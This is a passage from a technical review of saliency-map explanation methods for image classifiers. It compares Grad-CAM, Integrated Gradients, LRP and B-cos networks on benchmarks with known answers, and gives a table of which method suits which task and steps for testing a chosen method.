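Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that LIME and KernelSHAP work on superpixels, which separate the bird from the background before the explanation begins. This partly explains the two methods' high AUC. The known answer may also be wrong for some parts of the bird. An eye inside the head is invisible in a silhouette, but the removal rule sets its pixels to black, which makes a hole in the head. The network's reaction to that hole is weak evidence of the eye's importance.

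On the tables, the gradient map's score of 0.98 follows almost directly from the definition of importance. The known answer is the effect of lowering one input by a single small step, which is nearly a derivative. Take the first two terms of the sine function behind the labels:

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2)

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2, the first sine is at its peak, where it is flat. Lowering x₂ by 0.01 changes the sum about 60 times as much as lowering x₁ by 0.01, so the known answer assigns almost all the importance to x₂. But measured from zero, x₁ contributes 0.5 and x₂ only 0.08. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gets a low score because it correctly measures these contributions, which differ from the known answer.

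### Why the rankings differ

The table lists the main methods in each test from best to worst.

| Test | Order |
|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, simple questions, mass accuracy | LRP, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, gradient map, input×gradient, Grad-CAM |
| FunnyBirds, ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, input×gradient, RISE |
| FunnyBirds, VGG16 | Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, RISE, input×gradient |
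| Silhouettes, similarity | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, gradient map, RISE, KernelSHAP, LIME |
| Silhouettes, AUC | LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, gradient map |
| Tables, similarity | gradient map, LORE, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, LIME |

Grad-CAM's ranking depends on the size of the target and on the network. In CLEVR-XAI, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when Arras and colleagues kept only questions about large objects. The Relation Network also processes the positions in its last feature maps separately, in pairs, so one position can matter much more than its neighbour. Grad-CAM's averaging hides these differences, but it does no harm on a ResNet. FunnyBirds also penalises blur less, because a blurred heatmap can still give a part the right total.

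The gradient map's rank depends mostly on how a test defines the right answer. It ranks first when the right answer is the effect of a tiny change, but low when it is an object's outline. Its high recall on Tjoa and Guan's cells is consistent with this, because recall doesn't penalize marks on the background.

Scores also depend on whether a heatmap keeps the signs of its values. CLEVR-XAI doesn't require signs, because its masks only show which object is relevant. In FunnyBirds, removing the signs from Integrated Gradients slightly improved completeness but reduced contrastivity. Hesse and colleagues suggest that negative values help to identify parts that don't belong to the class.

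Integrated Gradients did beat input×gradient in both tests, on the Relation Network in CLEVR-XAI and on all three FunnyBirds networks in the table above. But this order depends on the reference image, since the black one would have reversed it in CLEVR-XAI.

### What attention changes

In a vision transformer's attention layers, the output for each image patch is a weighted average over all the patches:

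O = A·V, with A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d)

V holds the values to be averaged and A holds the weights. The layer computes Q, K and V from the patches, and d is a scaling constant. The image therefore affects the output through both the values and the weights.

If two patches have values 3 and 1 and weights of one half each, the output O is 2. A softmax turns two numbers, called logits, into these weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Raising the second logit shifts weight from the value 3 to the value 1 and lowers the output. The derivative of the output with respect to that logit is therefore negative, ½ × (1 − 2) = −½, although the second patch adds ½ to the output. The ordinary gradient handles this correctly, but the softmax makes every patch affect the weight of every other patch.

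A propagation rule needs a way to divide the credit between a weight and the value it multiplies. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives half to each. To pass the weights' share back through the softmax, it uses a linear approximation. From the formula that Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give for this step, it follows that logit j receives

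R(Zⱼ) = Zⱼ · (Rⱼ − Aⱼ·ΣₖRₖ)

where Zⱼ is the logit, Aⱼ its weight and Rⱼ the relevance that arrived at that weight. If both patches had the same value, each weight's relevance would be in proportion to the weight, and both logits would get zero. This makes sense, because it wouldn't matter which patch the network attended to.

In the example, the two attention weights receive 0.75 and 0.25. If both logits are 1, the logits receive 0.25 and −0.25. If both are 0, the attention weights are the same, but both logits receive 0. A logit of 0 can therefore influence the output and still receive 0, as an input of 0 can with input×gradient.

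Attention Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final classification. It doesn't use class scores, so its map is the same for every class.

FunnyBirds tests these ideas where the right answer is known. Integrated Gradients did about as well on its transformer, ViT-B/16, as on its two convolutional networks, while Grad-CAM and input×gradient did worse on the transformer than on either convolutional network. A propagation method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf designed for transformers in 2021 had the second-highest score of all 24 combinations of method and network. Rollout produces the same map for every species, so it can't get any credit for contrastivity, which requires the maps for two species to differ. Its mean score therefore can't exceed two thirds.

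### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Many newer transformers don't use the plain attention of ViT-B/16. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, using 1,000 photographs with outlined objects. Some of the newer networks restrict attention to small windows, some mix it with convolutions, and two EfficientViT models replace the softmax with a linear calculation that takes less compute.

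They first used the pointing game, with a box around each object as the target, and compared the methods' rankings for each pair of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking on every network. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT.

This somewhat overstates the differences. The boxes are so large that a random point lands inside 61% of the time, and eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, so much of the ranking there depends on small differences. For six of the methods, Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of the map's value inside the exact outline, which is the same as mass accuracy. A random map would score 0.18 on this measure.

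| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B (windows) | MaxViT-S (windows and grid) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Input×gradient | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

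Grad-CAM had a perfect score on Swin-B in the pointing game, but only about half of its heatmap's value lies on the object. Ranking the methods by this share also gives a more consistent order across networks than the pointing game does. Grad-CAM or VarGrad came first on all eight networks. The large reversal occurs on the two EfficientViTs, where Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ fall to the bottom.

An outline on a photograph isn't a known answer, because a network may recognise a boat partly by the water, and a correct map would then mark the water too. So we can't conclude from the scores that a map with 0.56 on the object is 44% wrong, or that a method explains one network more faithfully than another. Nishankar and colleagues also explain the predicted class, which may not be the class of the outlined object. They take absolute values of every map, so the scores don't measure whether the signs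 are correct.

Comparing methods on the same network is safer. On EfficientViT-B2, VarGrad puts 57% of its value on the object, so the score is sensitive to the object's pixels, but Grad-CAM puts only 27% there. It is therefore more likely that Grad-CAM is failing than that the network ignores the object. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM fails because linear attention lets every position draw on the whole image, so a position in the last layer no longer corresponds to the same place in the image. That can't be the whole reason, because ViT-B/16 also mixes information from the whole image and Grad-CAM does well on it.

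Integrated Gradients looks much worse here than in FunnyBirds. On ViT-B/16, its pointing game score was 0.64, barely above chance. But a single stray speck can decide the pointing game, while FunnyBirds adds up signed values over a whole part, which cancels much of the noise. A noisy map may be good enough to compare a beak with a wing but useless for finding a precise spot.

Attention Rollout also scored 0.64. Its maps changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the image, but a nearly flat map changes little whatever the network does. Grad-CAM++ was stable on ResNet-50 but extremely unstable on ViT-B/16. Its formula divides by a quantity that can come close to zero, and Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention across the whole image makes this more likely.

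AttnLRP reached 0.83 in the pointing game on ViT-B/16, behind Grad-CAM (0.93), LIME (0.87) and SmoothGrad (0.85). It was not among the six methods scored against the outlines, so these results don't show how well it handles fine detail. Nishankar and colleagues left it out on the networks that use other forms of attention, which its published rules don't cover. They name FunnyBirds as a possible next test for the networks they compared.

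## Can a network be trained or built to give correct detailed maps?

If the best heatmap method depends on the network, researchers can change the network. PatternLocal and RefineCAM process the map and leave the classifier unchanged. Other approaches train a network to produce the map directly, adjust the training so that existing heatmap methods work better, or build the network so that its whole calculation reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels.

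### Training a network to draw the mask

Tjoa and Guan designed mabCAM (magnitude-banded class activation mapping) for their synthetic cells. It is a small classifier with a second output that labels pixels. Its convolution layers shrink the image quickly and end in two sets of feature maps, the query and the key. The network multiplies the two to get a 48 by 48 grid, from which it computes the class. For the second output, a separate stack of layers enlarges the query to roughly the size of the image and labels every pixel as discriminative feature, cell body or background. The network has 82,376 parameters, compared with over 20 million in a ResNet50.

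Both outputs learn together from 4,096 images with masks. Training minimises

loss = class error + 5 · pixel error

where each error is a cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. The trained network classified 90.04% of the test images correctly. Its maps had a mean precision and recall above 0.8 on the five-band score, whereas the post-hoc methods at most barely passed a precision of 0.4.

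Much of this lead was to be expected, because mabCAM was trained on the kind of mask later used to score it, while the post-hoc methods had no access to masks. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge this and present the result as evidence that users can get maps to match a definition they have agreed on beforehand.

It is less clear that the map explains the classification. The network draws the map without using the layer that produces the class, so replacing that layer's weights with random numbers would make the predictions useless but leave the map unchanged. The network also draws only one map per image, whichever class the user asks about.

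In mabCAM's favour, the class and map outputs share their early layers, so the class may well depend on the features that the map marks. In one misclassified image, the map marked the edge of a cell as a feature although the cell had no tail. This error is consistent with such a dependence, but a separate network trained only to outline tails could make the same mistake.

The article doesn't report a test with a planted cue, which would settle the question. The tester would add a yellow square to the corner of every training image of a one-tailed cell, leave the masks unchanged, and train the network. The tester would then add the square to images of plain cells. If the network classified these cells as one-tailed, it would be using the square, and a correct map would have to mark the square. A map that still marked only the cell would be a segmentation, which outlines the parts of the object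 without showing how the network chose the class.

### Making the class depend on the map

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, designed a classifier for chest X-rays that computes the class from the map and nothing else. For each disease, a generator network learns a change M(x) that makes the X-ray x look free of that disease:

x̂ = x + M(x)

A second network is trained to distinguish the altered images from real images without the disease, and a penalty keeps the changes small. An X-ray with an enlarged heart needs a large change and a healthy one needs almost none, so a simple logistic regression can predict the disease from a shrunken copy of the change map M(x).

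This rules out a map unrelated to the prediction, but the generator still takes the whole X-ray as input. It could detect a hospital tag and draw a change on the heart in response. The logistic regression would then depend entirely on the marked heart, and the map would not show the tag.

Sun and colleagues steer the maps with a penalty called the energy loss, which falls as more of a map's positive value lies inside an annotated region. When they have only bounding boxes, they combine all the boxes for a disease into one rough mask. They also planted false cues in X-rays, and report that the average map for a class revealed the cues and that the penalty made the network rely on them less.

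Training with a penalty on marks outside a mask can also produce a network that still uses a cue but no longer shows it in the heatmap. Suppose the effect of a bright tag has saturated, so that a small change to the tag leaves the score the same. A penalty on the gradient map then does not register the tag, although removing the tag would lower the score. A penalty based on Integrated Gradients with a black reference could catch this case. With any such penalty, the developer still has to add and remove the cue to check whether the network has stopped using it.

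### Retraining only the last layer

Maps can improve a great deal without any masks. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained image networks and trained only a new final layer to name the classes. They trained one version with the usual softmax cross-entropy and another with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

The table gives the maps' scores, in per cent, on GridPG, the test on grids of photographs. It compares LRP on ordinary ResNet-50 networks with the built-in maps of B-cos networks, a design described below. Each row is a different way of training the frozen part. The first three use images without labels, and CLIP uses images with captions.

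| Frozen network | LRP, softmax | LRP, binary | B-cos, softmax | B-cos, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 50 | 80 | 48 | 81 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 43 | 71 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 | 43 | 80 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 | – | – |

Gairola and colleagues trace the difference to the softmax, which ignores any shift shared by all the class scores. Suppose a grid shows a dog and a cat, and the frozen network supplies one feature from each photograph, a₁ from the dog and a₂ from the cat, both equal to 1. These two final layers make identical predictions:

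| | Dog score | Cat score | Difference | Share of the dog map on the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ − a₂ | 1 |
| Layer 2 | a₁ + 2a₂ | 3a₂ | a₁ − a₂ | 1/3 |

Softmax training gives the two layers the same loss, but binary training penalizes layer 2 because it gives a photograph of a cat alone a dog score of 2, which counts as a wrong "yes". In a real example, Gairola and colleagues built two equivalent final layers whose LRP maps scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

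Binary training removes an arbitrary part of the score. It doesn't repair a faulty method, since both dog maps in the table are correct for the score they explain. Explaining the difference between the dog and cat scores would remove the same part without retraining.

Input×gradient and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks. On three vision transformers, a propagation method gained 4 to 16 points, but Attention Rollout also gained 0.4 to 5. Rollout uses only the attention weights, which were frozen, so its maps can't have changed. The two versions may have been tested on different images, so gains of a few points on these transformers are weak evidence.

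Replacing the single final layer with three B-cos layers helped further. For Integrated Gradients on the DINO network, the grid score rose from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. These grids test only whether a map highlights the right photograph. Gairola and colleagues also measured how much of the map falls inside bounding boxes and saw the largest gains for small boxes. This is encouraging for small objects but doesn't test the detail within them.

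### Networks that reduce to a weighted sum

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the units themselves. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A B-cos unit computes

output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and most B-cos networks use B = 2.

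For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, a B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a weighted sum of 5 and a cosine of 1, so it outputs 5 · 1 = 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. An ordinary unit could make up for a poor match with larger weights, but a B-cos unit reaches its maximum output, the length of the input, only when its weights point in the same direction as the input. Training for high scores on the correct class therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class.

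For any one image, the cosine factors are just numbers. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix, and the product of all these matrices, W(x), gives the class scores exactly:

S = W(x) · x

A pixel's contribution is its value times its entry in the matrix row for the class. The layers have no biases, so the contributions add up exactly to the class score. Böhle and colleagues also encode each colour twice, as r, g, b and 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b. A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute to the score, whereas input×gradient on ordinary RGB values always gives it zero.

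Input×gradient also adds up exactly in a ReLU network without biases, but here the pressure to match the input changes what the network learns, which makes the sum easier to read. On grids of nine photographs, the built-in maps scored close to perfect and beat every post-hoc method Böhle and colleagues tried. However, they smoothed the maps with a 15 by 15 window before scoring them, and a grid score is weak evidence of accuracy in fine detail.

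The sum also omits how each input affects the cosine. For the unit with weights (1, 0), it gives the two inputs contributions of 1.8 and 0, but setting the second input to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3 because the remaining input then matches the weights perfectly. Input×gradient takes the change in the cosine into account and gives about 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. B-cos papers call their maps faithful because the maps reproduce the sum that the network computed, but the maps don't necessarily predict how removing a pixel changes the output.

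### What B-cos networks cost

In the 2022 experiments on ImageNet, three of four B-cos networks were 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points less accurate than their ordinary versions, and the fourth was 0.6 points more accurate. Training and running them took up to 60% longer.

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, avoided training from scratch. They took an ordinary trained network, removed its biases, set B to 2 and trained it further. Six of their twelve networks show the range of results (accuracy in per cent):

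| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

Five of the twelve converted networks beat the ordinary ones. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, which the ordinary networks didn't get. The newer ResNet-50 weights already came from a longer training run, and converting that network lowered the score by 3.6 points. That row is probably the most relevant for a developer who would otherwise use the best available weights.

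In a ResNet-18 with B-cos units, removing the biases raised the maps' grid score from 47.2% to 87.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 71%.

Later work has extended the B-cos design. *FaCT* (2025) uses B-cos layers to trace concepts inside a classifier back to pixels, and *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies them to image generators. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies them to networks that process graphs. In four of its comparisons with an ordinary network, the B-cos version tied once, did worse twice, and did clearly better on a benchmark made from images of digits.

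*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test for fine detail in medical images. The standard B-cos maps of X-rays had severe grid patterns, which, like those in gradient maps, come from filters that move two pixels at a time. B-cos maps reproduce the network's calculation, so they reproduce its grid too. To remove the grid, the researchers had to change the network so that it either blurs each feature map before shrinking it or filters out the highest spatial frequencies.

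On X-rays with boxes around signs of pneumonia, the two fixes raised the overlap between the ResNet50 maps and the boxes from 4.7% to about 10%, but the share of positive value inside the boxes fell from 24% to between 20% and 21%. The paper states that boxes cover 11.65% of the image area. If this figure applies to the pneumonia images, a uniform map would have about 12% of its positive value inside the boxes, so the ResNet50 maps are better than chance. Most of their positive value still lies outside the boxes, though some of it could be correct, since a network may compare a cloudy patch with the clear lung around it.

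On the same X-rays, accuracy was 83.5% for the ordinary ResNet50, 80.5% for the B-cos version and between 79% and 80% for the B-cos version with the fixes. The B-cos versions detected 75 to 79% of the pneumonia cases, compared with 51% for the ordinary ResNet50, so their lower accuracy must come from more false alarms.

### Which masks, and which definition?

Better masks would help all of these efforts. They are needed to train a network like mabCAM and to test a B-cos network. For synthetic cells, a program draws the masks, but for real images someone has to mark the pixels by hand. Most large collections of chest X-rays don't even have bounding boxes, and a box can't show whether a map follows the exact edge of a lesion. Tjoa and Guan suggest that a few annotated examples might be enough to train the map, but they leave this to future work.

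Anyone who draws a mask must first decide what it should contain. Haufe and colleagues complain that most explanation methods exist only as algorithms, without a statement of the problem they solve. The inventors of LIME, for instance, never defined which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm's output became the definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state the question first, then define a correct answer, and then use proofs and data with known answers to check whether a method finds it.

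They also argue that networks built to be interpretable have the same problem. The linear model with two inputs in their suppressor example is as easy to read as a model can be, yet it gives weight to an input that contains no information about the class. In a medical version, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Someone who reads the model's weights correctly could still conclude that age is related to the disease.

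The same ambiguity would affect a skin classifier that uses the skin around a mole to correct for lighting. A B-cos map could mark that skin because it contributes to the score. A network trained on masks would mark it only if the annotator had. Haufe and colleagues expect different uses to need different definitions, so annotators would have to know whether a mask should show what the network uses or what distinguishes the classes.

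## Which method suits which task when fine detail matters?

Most people who need a heatmap already have a trained classifier and no masks to retrain it with, so they must choose among existing methods. The evidence shows more clearly which methods to avoid than which to use. It also suggests first asking whether the task needs a heatmap.

### When to alter the image instead

If a user can name the part in question and edit it convincingly, changing that part and rerunning the network gives a more direct answer than a heatmap. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024), researchers inserted an artificial lesion into healthy white matter on a brain scan. The network's score there rose above 0.3, enough for it to outline a lesion.

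Removing a part works the same way. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) filled in the cancers on mammograms with surrounding tissue and measured how far the classifiers' scores fell. A filled-in patch can disturb a network just by looking artificial, so Jaheen also filled in up to five patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted their average effect.

Testing a classifier on new data can be enough to confirm a suspected shortcut. An experiment in the study *Feature salience* used 4,800 photographs of dogs and 4,800 of cats, with a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The trained networks scored a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on photographs watermarked in similar proportions, but only 79% of the time when half of each class had the watermark, which shows that they relied on it.

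The heatmaps would not have revealed that a network was using the watermark as a shortcut. All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average value per pixel, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether the training watermarks were biased or balanced explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in this ratio. Some of the highlighting may be correct, because networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on photographs that had them. But a user who sees a bright watermark can't tell whether the network uses it as a shortcut or whether it only interferes with the classification.

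A heatmap is still worth making when nobody knows which part to alter, or when any edit would make the image unlike those the network was trained on. If either of two parts is enough to identify the class, the tester has to remove both together.

### Methods by task

In the table, "strong" means that a proof or simple calculation agrees with several experiments. "Moderate" means that experiments with known answers agree on a few networks. "Weak" means that the tests disagree or that the advice is based on selected pictures.

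| Task | Worth trying | Avoid | Failure to watch for | Check | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object | Grad-CAM at the last convolution layer; composite LRP | Deconvnet; Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM marks places the score didn't use, because it averages the gradient over positions | Put two objects in one image and explain each | Moderate for photographs; both methods failed on brain scans |
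| Outline a small feature | SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT at the pixels; maps from an early layer | Last-layer Grad-CAM; Guided Backpropagation | Empty interiors, because early filters respond to edges; lattices, because filters skip pixels | Plant a feature of the same size | Weak |
| Compare two classes | Signed Integrated Gradients or input×gradient for the difference between the two scores | Guided Backpropagation; Deconvnet; LRP z+ in every layer | The same map for every class, because the method drops negative signals | Explain a class picked at random | Strong on what to avoid, moderate on what to try |
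| Read evidence for and against | Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, with signs and a stated reference | LRP z+; Grad-CAM; absolute values | Signs that flip, because the method measures from a reference | Remove the part and see which way the score moves | Moderate |
| Confirm a suspected shortcut | Adding and removing the cue | Any heatmap on its own | Bright marks on a cue the network ignores, because the cue is conspicuous | Explain a network known to ignore the cue | Strong |
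| Explain dark features | Gradient map with absolute values; Integrated Gradients with several references | Input×gradient; LRP epsilon; a black reference | Zeros on black pixels, because the method multiplies by the pixel's value | Reverse the brightness scale | Strong on the failure, weak on which reference to use |

The check for dark features comes from *Feature salience*. The researchers retrained the networks with 1 standing for black and 0 for white. This arbitrary choice of scale left the pictures and the accuracy essentially unchanged, but it changed the explanations. GradientSHAP and LRP's epsilon rule gave the bright watermark less than its usual share instead of more, and Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training data.

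Someone who wants to keep input×gradient can replace the pixel's value with its distance from a chosen brightness x′:

(xᵢ − x′) · ∂S/∂xᵢ

With a white baseline x′, a black pixel in the earlier darkness detector example gets an attribution of 1 instead of 0. The user still has to justify the choice of x′, and the brightness of the surrounding skin or tissue is a reasonable starting point.

The row on small features deserves the most caution because Tjoa and Guan based their advice about them on pictures rather than separate scores.

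### Very small targets

Tissue slides and satellite pictures can have many millions of pixels, too many for most networks to process at once. Software usually cuts such an image into patches and trains the network on each patch with the label of the whole image, even if only a few patches contain the feature the label is based on. *A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers & their Explanations* (Machiraju, Plevritis and Mallick, 2022) presents MISO, a program that generates large test images for this setting. MISO produces six kinds of synthetic image, and a seventh data set uses the outlines of cells from 184 lung cancer samples.

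The study compared an ordinary VGG-19 with a VGG that has attention modules. It averaged the absolute values of the gradient map over each patch of 96 by 96 pixels (224 by 224 for the lung samples) and marked every patch with more than twice the mean value. For the VGG with attention modules, it also scored the attention maps and reported the better result. The F-measure combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The error is the average difference between the map and the mask before the threshold is applied.

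| What sets the classes apart | F-measure, VGG-19 | F-measure, attention VGG | Error, VGG-19 | Error, attention VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large black or white shapes | 0.475 | 0.609 | 0.427 | 0.430 |
| Shapes made of black or white dots, 10 pixels in radius | 0 | 0.691 | 0.206 | 0.205 |
| Black circles inside a white shape | 0 | 0.350 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Shapes made of small copies of themselves | 0 | 0.664 | 0.331 | 0.313 |
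| Lung cancer cells | 0 | 0.390 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

VGG-19 scored zero in six of the seven data sets. Machiraju and colleagues conclude that the attention network is much easier to interpret, but the zeros probably exaggerate the difference. Another of their measures took the value they assign to blank maps, so it seems that no patch passed the threshold of twice the mean. This would happen with a nearly even map. Before the threshold was applied, the two networks had almost the same errors.

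The low error for the black circles, 0.020, may show only that the circles are small, because a blank map has an error equal to the share of the image that the mask covers.

A heatmap may fail partly because the network has not learned the feature. On the shapes made of dots, VGG-19 classified about half of the object's patches correctly, compared with 99.8% for the attention network.

Anyone with small targets should therefore look at the map before applying a threshold and check the network's accuracy on single patches. Averaging also limits the detail, because one of the dots covers 3.4% of a patch and a single value per patch can't show where in the patch the dot lies.

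### Steps for choosing a method

1. Agree with the users on what counts as an explanation, since a doctor and a developer may need different masks.
2. Choose the question. For sensitivity, try the gradient map and SmoothGrad. For contribution, try Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. For a region, try Grad-CAM and composite LRP.
3. Before making any maps, decide how to treat negative values, how to combine the colour channels, which reference input to use and where to put the threshold.
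4. Plant a feature of known place and size in images like your own, and train the same type of network to detect it.
5. Add and remove the feature to confirm that the network's output depends on it.
6. Score the candidate methods against random maps and edge-filter maps, and drop any method that doesn't clearly beat both.
7. Give users the known failures along with the map.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong when choosing thresholds. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) turned heatmaps of brain scans into tumour outlines. For each scan, it tried thresholds from the 70th to the 97th percentile and kept the one whose outline best matched the true one. Nobody has the true outline for a new patient, so the resulting scores are better than a clinic could expect. *RadPRISM* (2026) instead chose its thresholds on one set of chest X-rays and used them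 unchanged on another.

Planting a feature can also leave traces outside the mask. Baer (2026) presents *xaitimesynth*, a software package that plants features in time series, and warns that a network may learn such traces instead of the feature. For example, if software rescales each image after adding a bright mark, the rest of the image becomes slightly darker. A network could then recognise marked images by their background, and a correct heatmap would look wrong because it would highlight the background.

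### Artificial lesions on two backgrounds

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) carried out much of this procedure for brain lesions. If a clinic's doctors have agreed that a map should mark every lesion and nothing else, the clinic can use the study as a model for the remaining steps.

The researchers made images of 140 by 192 pixels. The background was either a real MRI slice or Perlin noise, a smooth, cloudy random pattern, cut to the shape of a brain. Images in one class had no lesion, and images in the other had two round lesions, 10 pixels across and at 30% intensity, in the upper half of the brain. The lesions had the same shapes and positions on both kinds of background. The researchers rescaled the backgrounds before adding the lesions, which avoids the trace described above.

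A network with eight convolution layers, trained on 42,000 images of each type, correctly classified an average of 98.3% of new noise images and 94.2% of new MRI images over three training runs. Only the lesions distinguished the classes, so the network must have used them. A clinic could confirm this for any single image by restoring the original background under the lesions.

The next test compared eight methods, nearly all with the default settings of a public software library, on 200 images with lesions. The choice of score mattered because the lesions are small. Two circular lesions, each 10 pixels across, cover about 157 of 26,880 pixels, or 0.6% of the image. A map that ranks every lesion pixel above 95% of the background has an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.95, which looks excellent, yet about 1,340 background pixels may still rank above the lesions. If a user then marked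 enough of the top-ranked pixels to include the lesions, about nine in ten of the marked pixels would be background.

Budding and colleagues saw this bias in their results, where almost every method had a high area under the curve, including some with poor maps. They put more trust in average precision and in precision at a strict threshold. By these two scores:

- the gradient map did well on both backgrounds;
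- LRP's basic rule did well on MRI slices and less well on noise;
- PatternNet did better on noise than on MRI slices.

Visually, the heatmaps showed similar differences. Those from the gradient and LRP's basic rule were cleaner on MRI slices, while those from Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution were cleaner on noise. Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background.

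A clinic that had tested only on noise might have picked PatternNet and got maps of brain anatomy. Methods that redraw the image also redraw whatever surrounds the lesion, and a real slice has many more sharp edges than cloudy noise. But the methods may not account for the whole difference between results on noise and on real slices, because each background had its own trained network. The same lesion is also harder to see on some backgrounds, since lowering the brightness by 30% changes a pixel of 0.8 by 0.24 but a pixel of 0.1 by only 0.03. Kim and colleagues also found lower scores on busier backgrounds.

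The gradient map would be the clinic's first candidate, but on images without lesions it marked lesions that weren't there, as did LRP's basic rule and PatternAttribution. This happened mostly on MRI slices. The researchers computed the scores only for images with lesions, because precision can't be measured without a lesion to find, so the scores don't reflect this serious fault. The gradient map's marks may correctly measure sensitivity, but a doctor would read them as lesions. The clinic should therefore run healthy scans too and count the false marks.

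The study also has no random or edge-filter maps to compare with. A random map would have an average precision of about 0.006, so beating it would prove little. An edge filter would be a harder test on MRI slices. If the gradient map passed that test, the clinic could show it with a note such as: "Bright areas show where small changes would alter the lesion score. We tested the map on lesions 10 pixels across. It sometimes marks lesions in healthy scans."

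Budding and colleagues asked for tests with lesions in both classes. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) later provided such a test, using MRI slices with regular or irregular lesions like those in the PatternLocal tests. Because the classes differ in lesion shape, and some parts of a lesion may show its shape better than others, a mask of the whole lesion is less certain to be the right answer. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, includes these images, so a clinic can try a method on them before building its own test.

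### Unaltered brain scans

An artificial lesion may still look different from real disease. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, left the scans of 45,760 people unaltered and constructed the labels instead. They started with measurements such as the volume of one brain structure. These also vary with head size and age, so a network could predict them from other parts of the brain. The researchers estimated this shared variation from measurements of other structures, subtracted it, and trained a three-dimensional ResNet-50 to predict the remainder. When they removed the structure from the scans, the network's predictions became nearly useless.

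SmoothGrad placed its values in the right structure most consistently. It also did best at finding real white-matter lesions, for which the researchers had a separate outline for each person. Grad-CAM's maps were diffuse or in the wrong place. LRP with its usual combinations of rules marked large areas outside the target, often at high-contrast borders such as those of the fluid-filled ventricles. Input×gradient did well, so LRP's errors probably come from the rules that favour positive contributions.

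On ordinary photographs, the order reversed. LRP and Grad-CAM did well, and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues attribute this to the difference between photographs and brain scans, but the networks also differed. The brain networks were three-dimensional and mostly predicted a quantity, while the photograph network was two-dimensional and chose a class. Whatever the cause, a ranking of methods on photographs is a poor guide to how they perform on brain scans.

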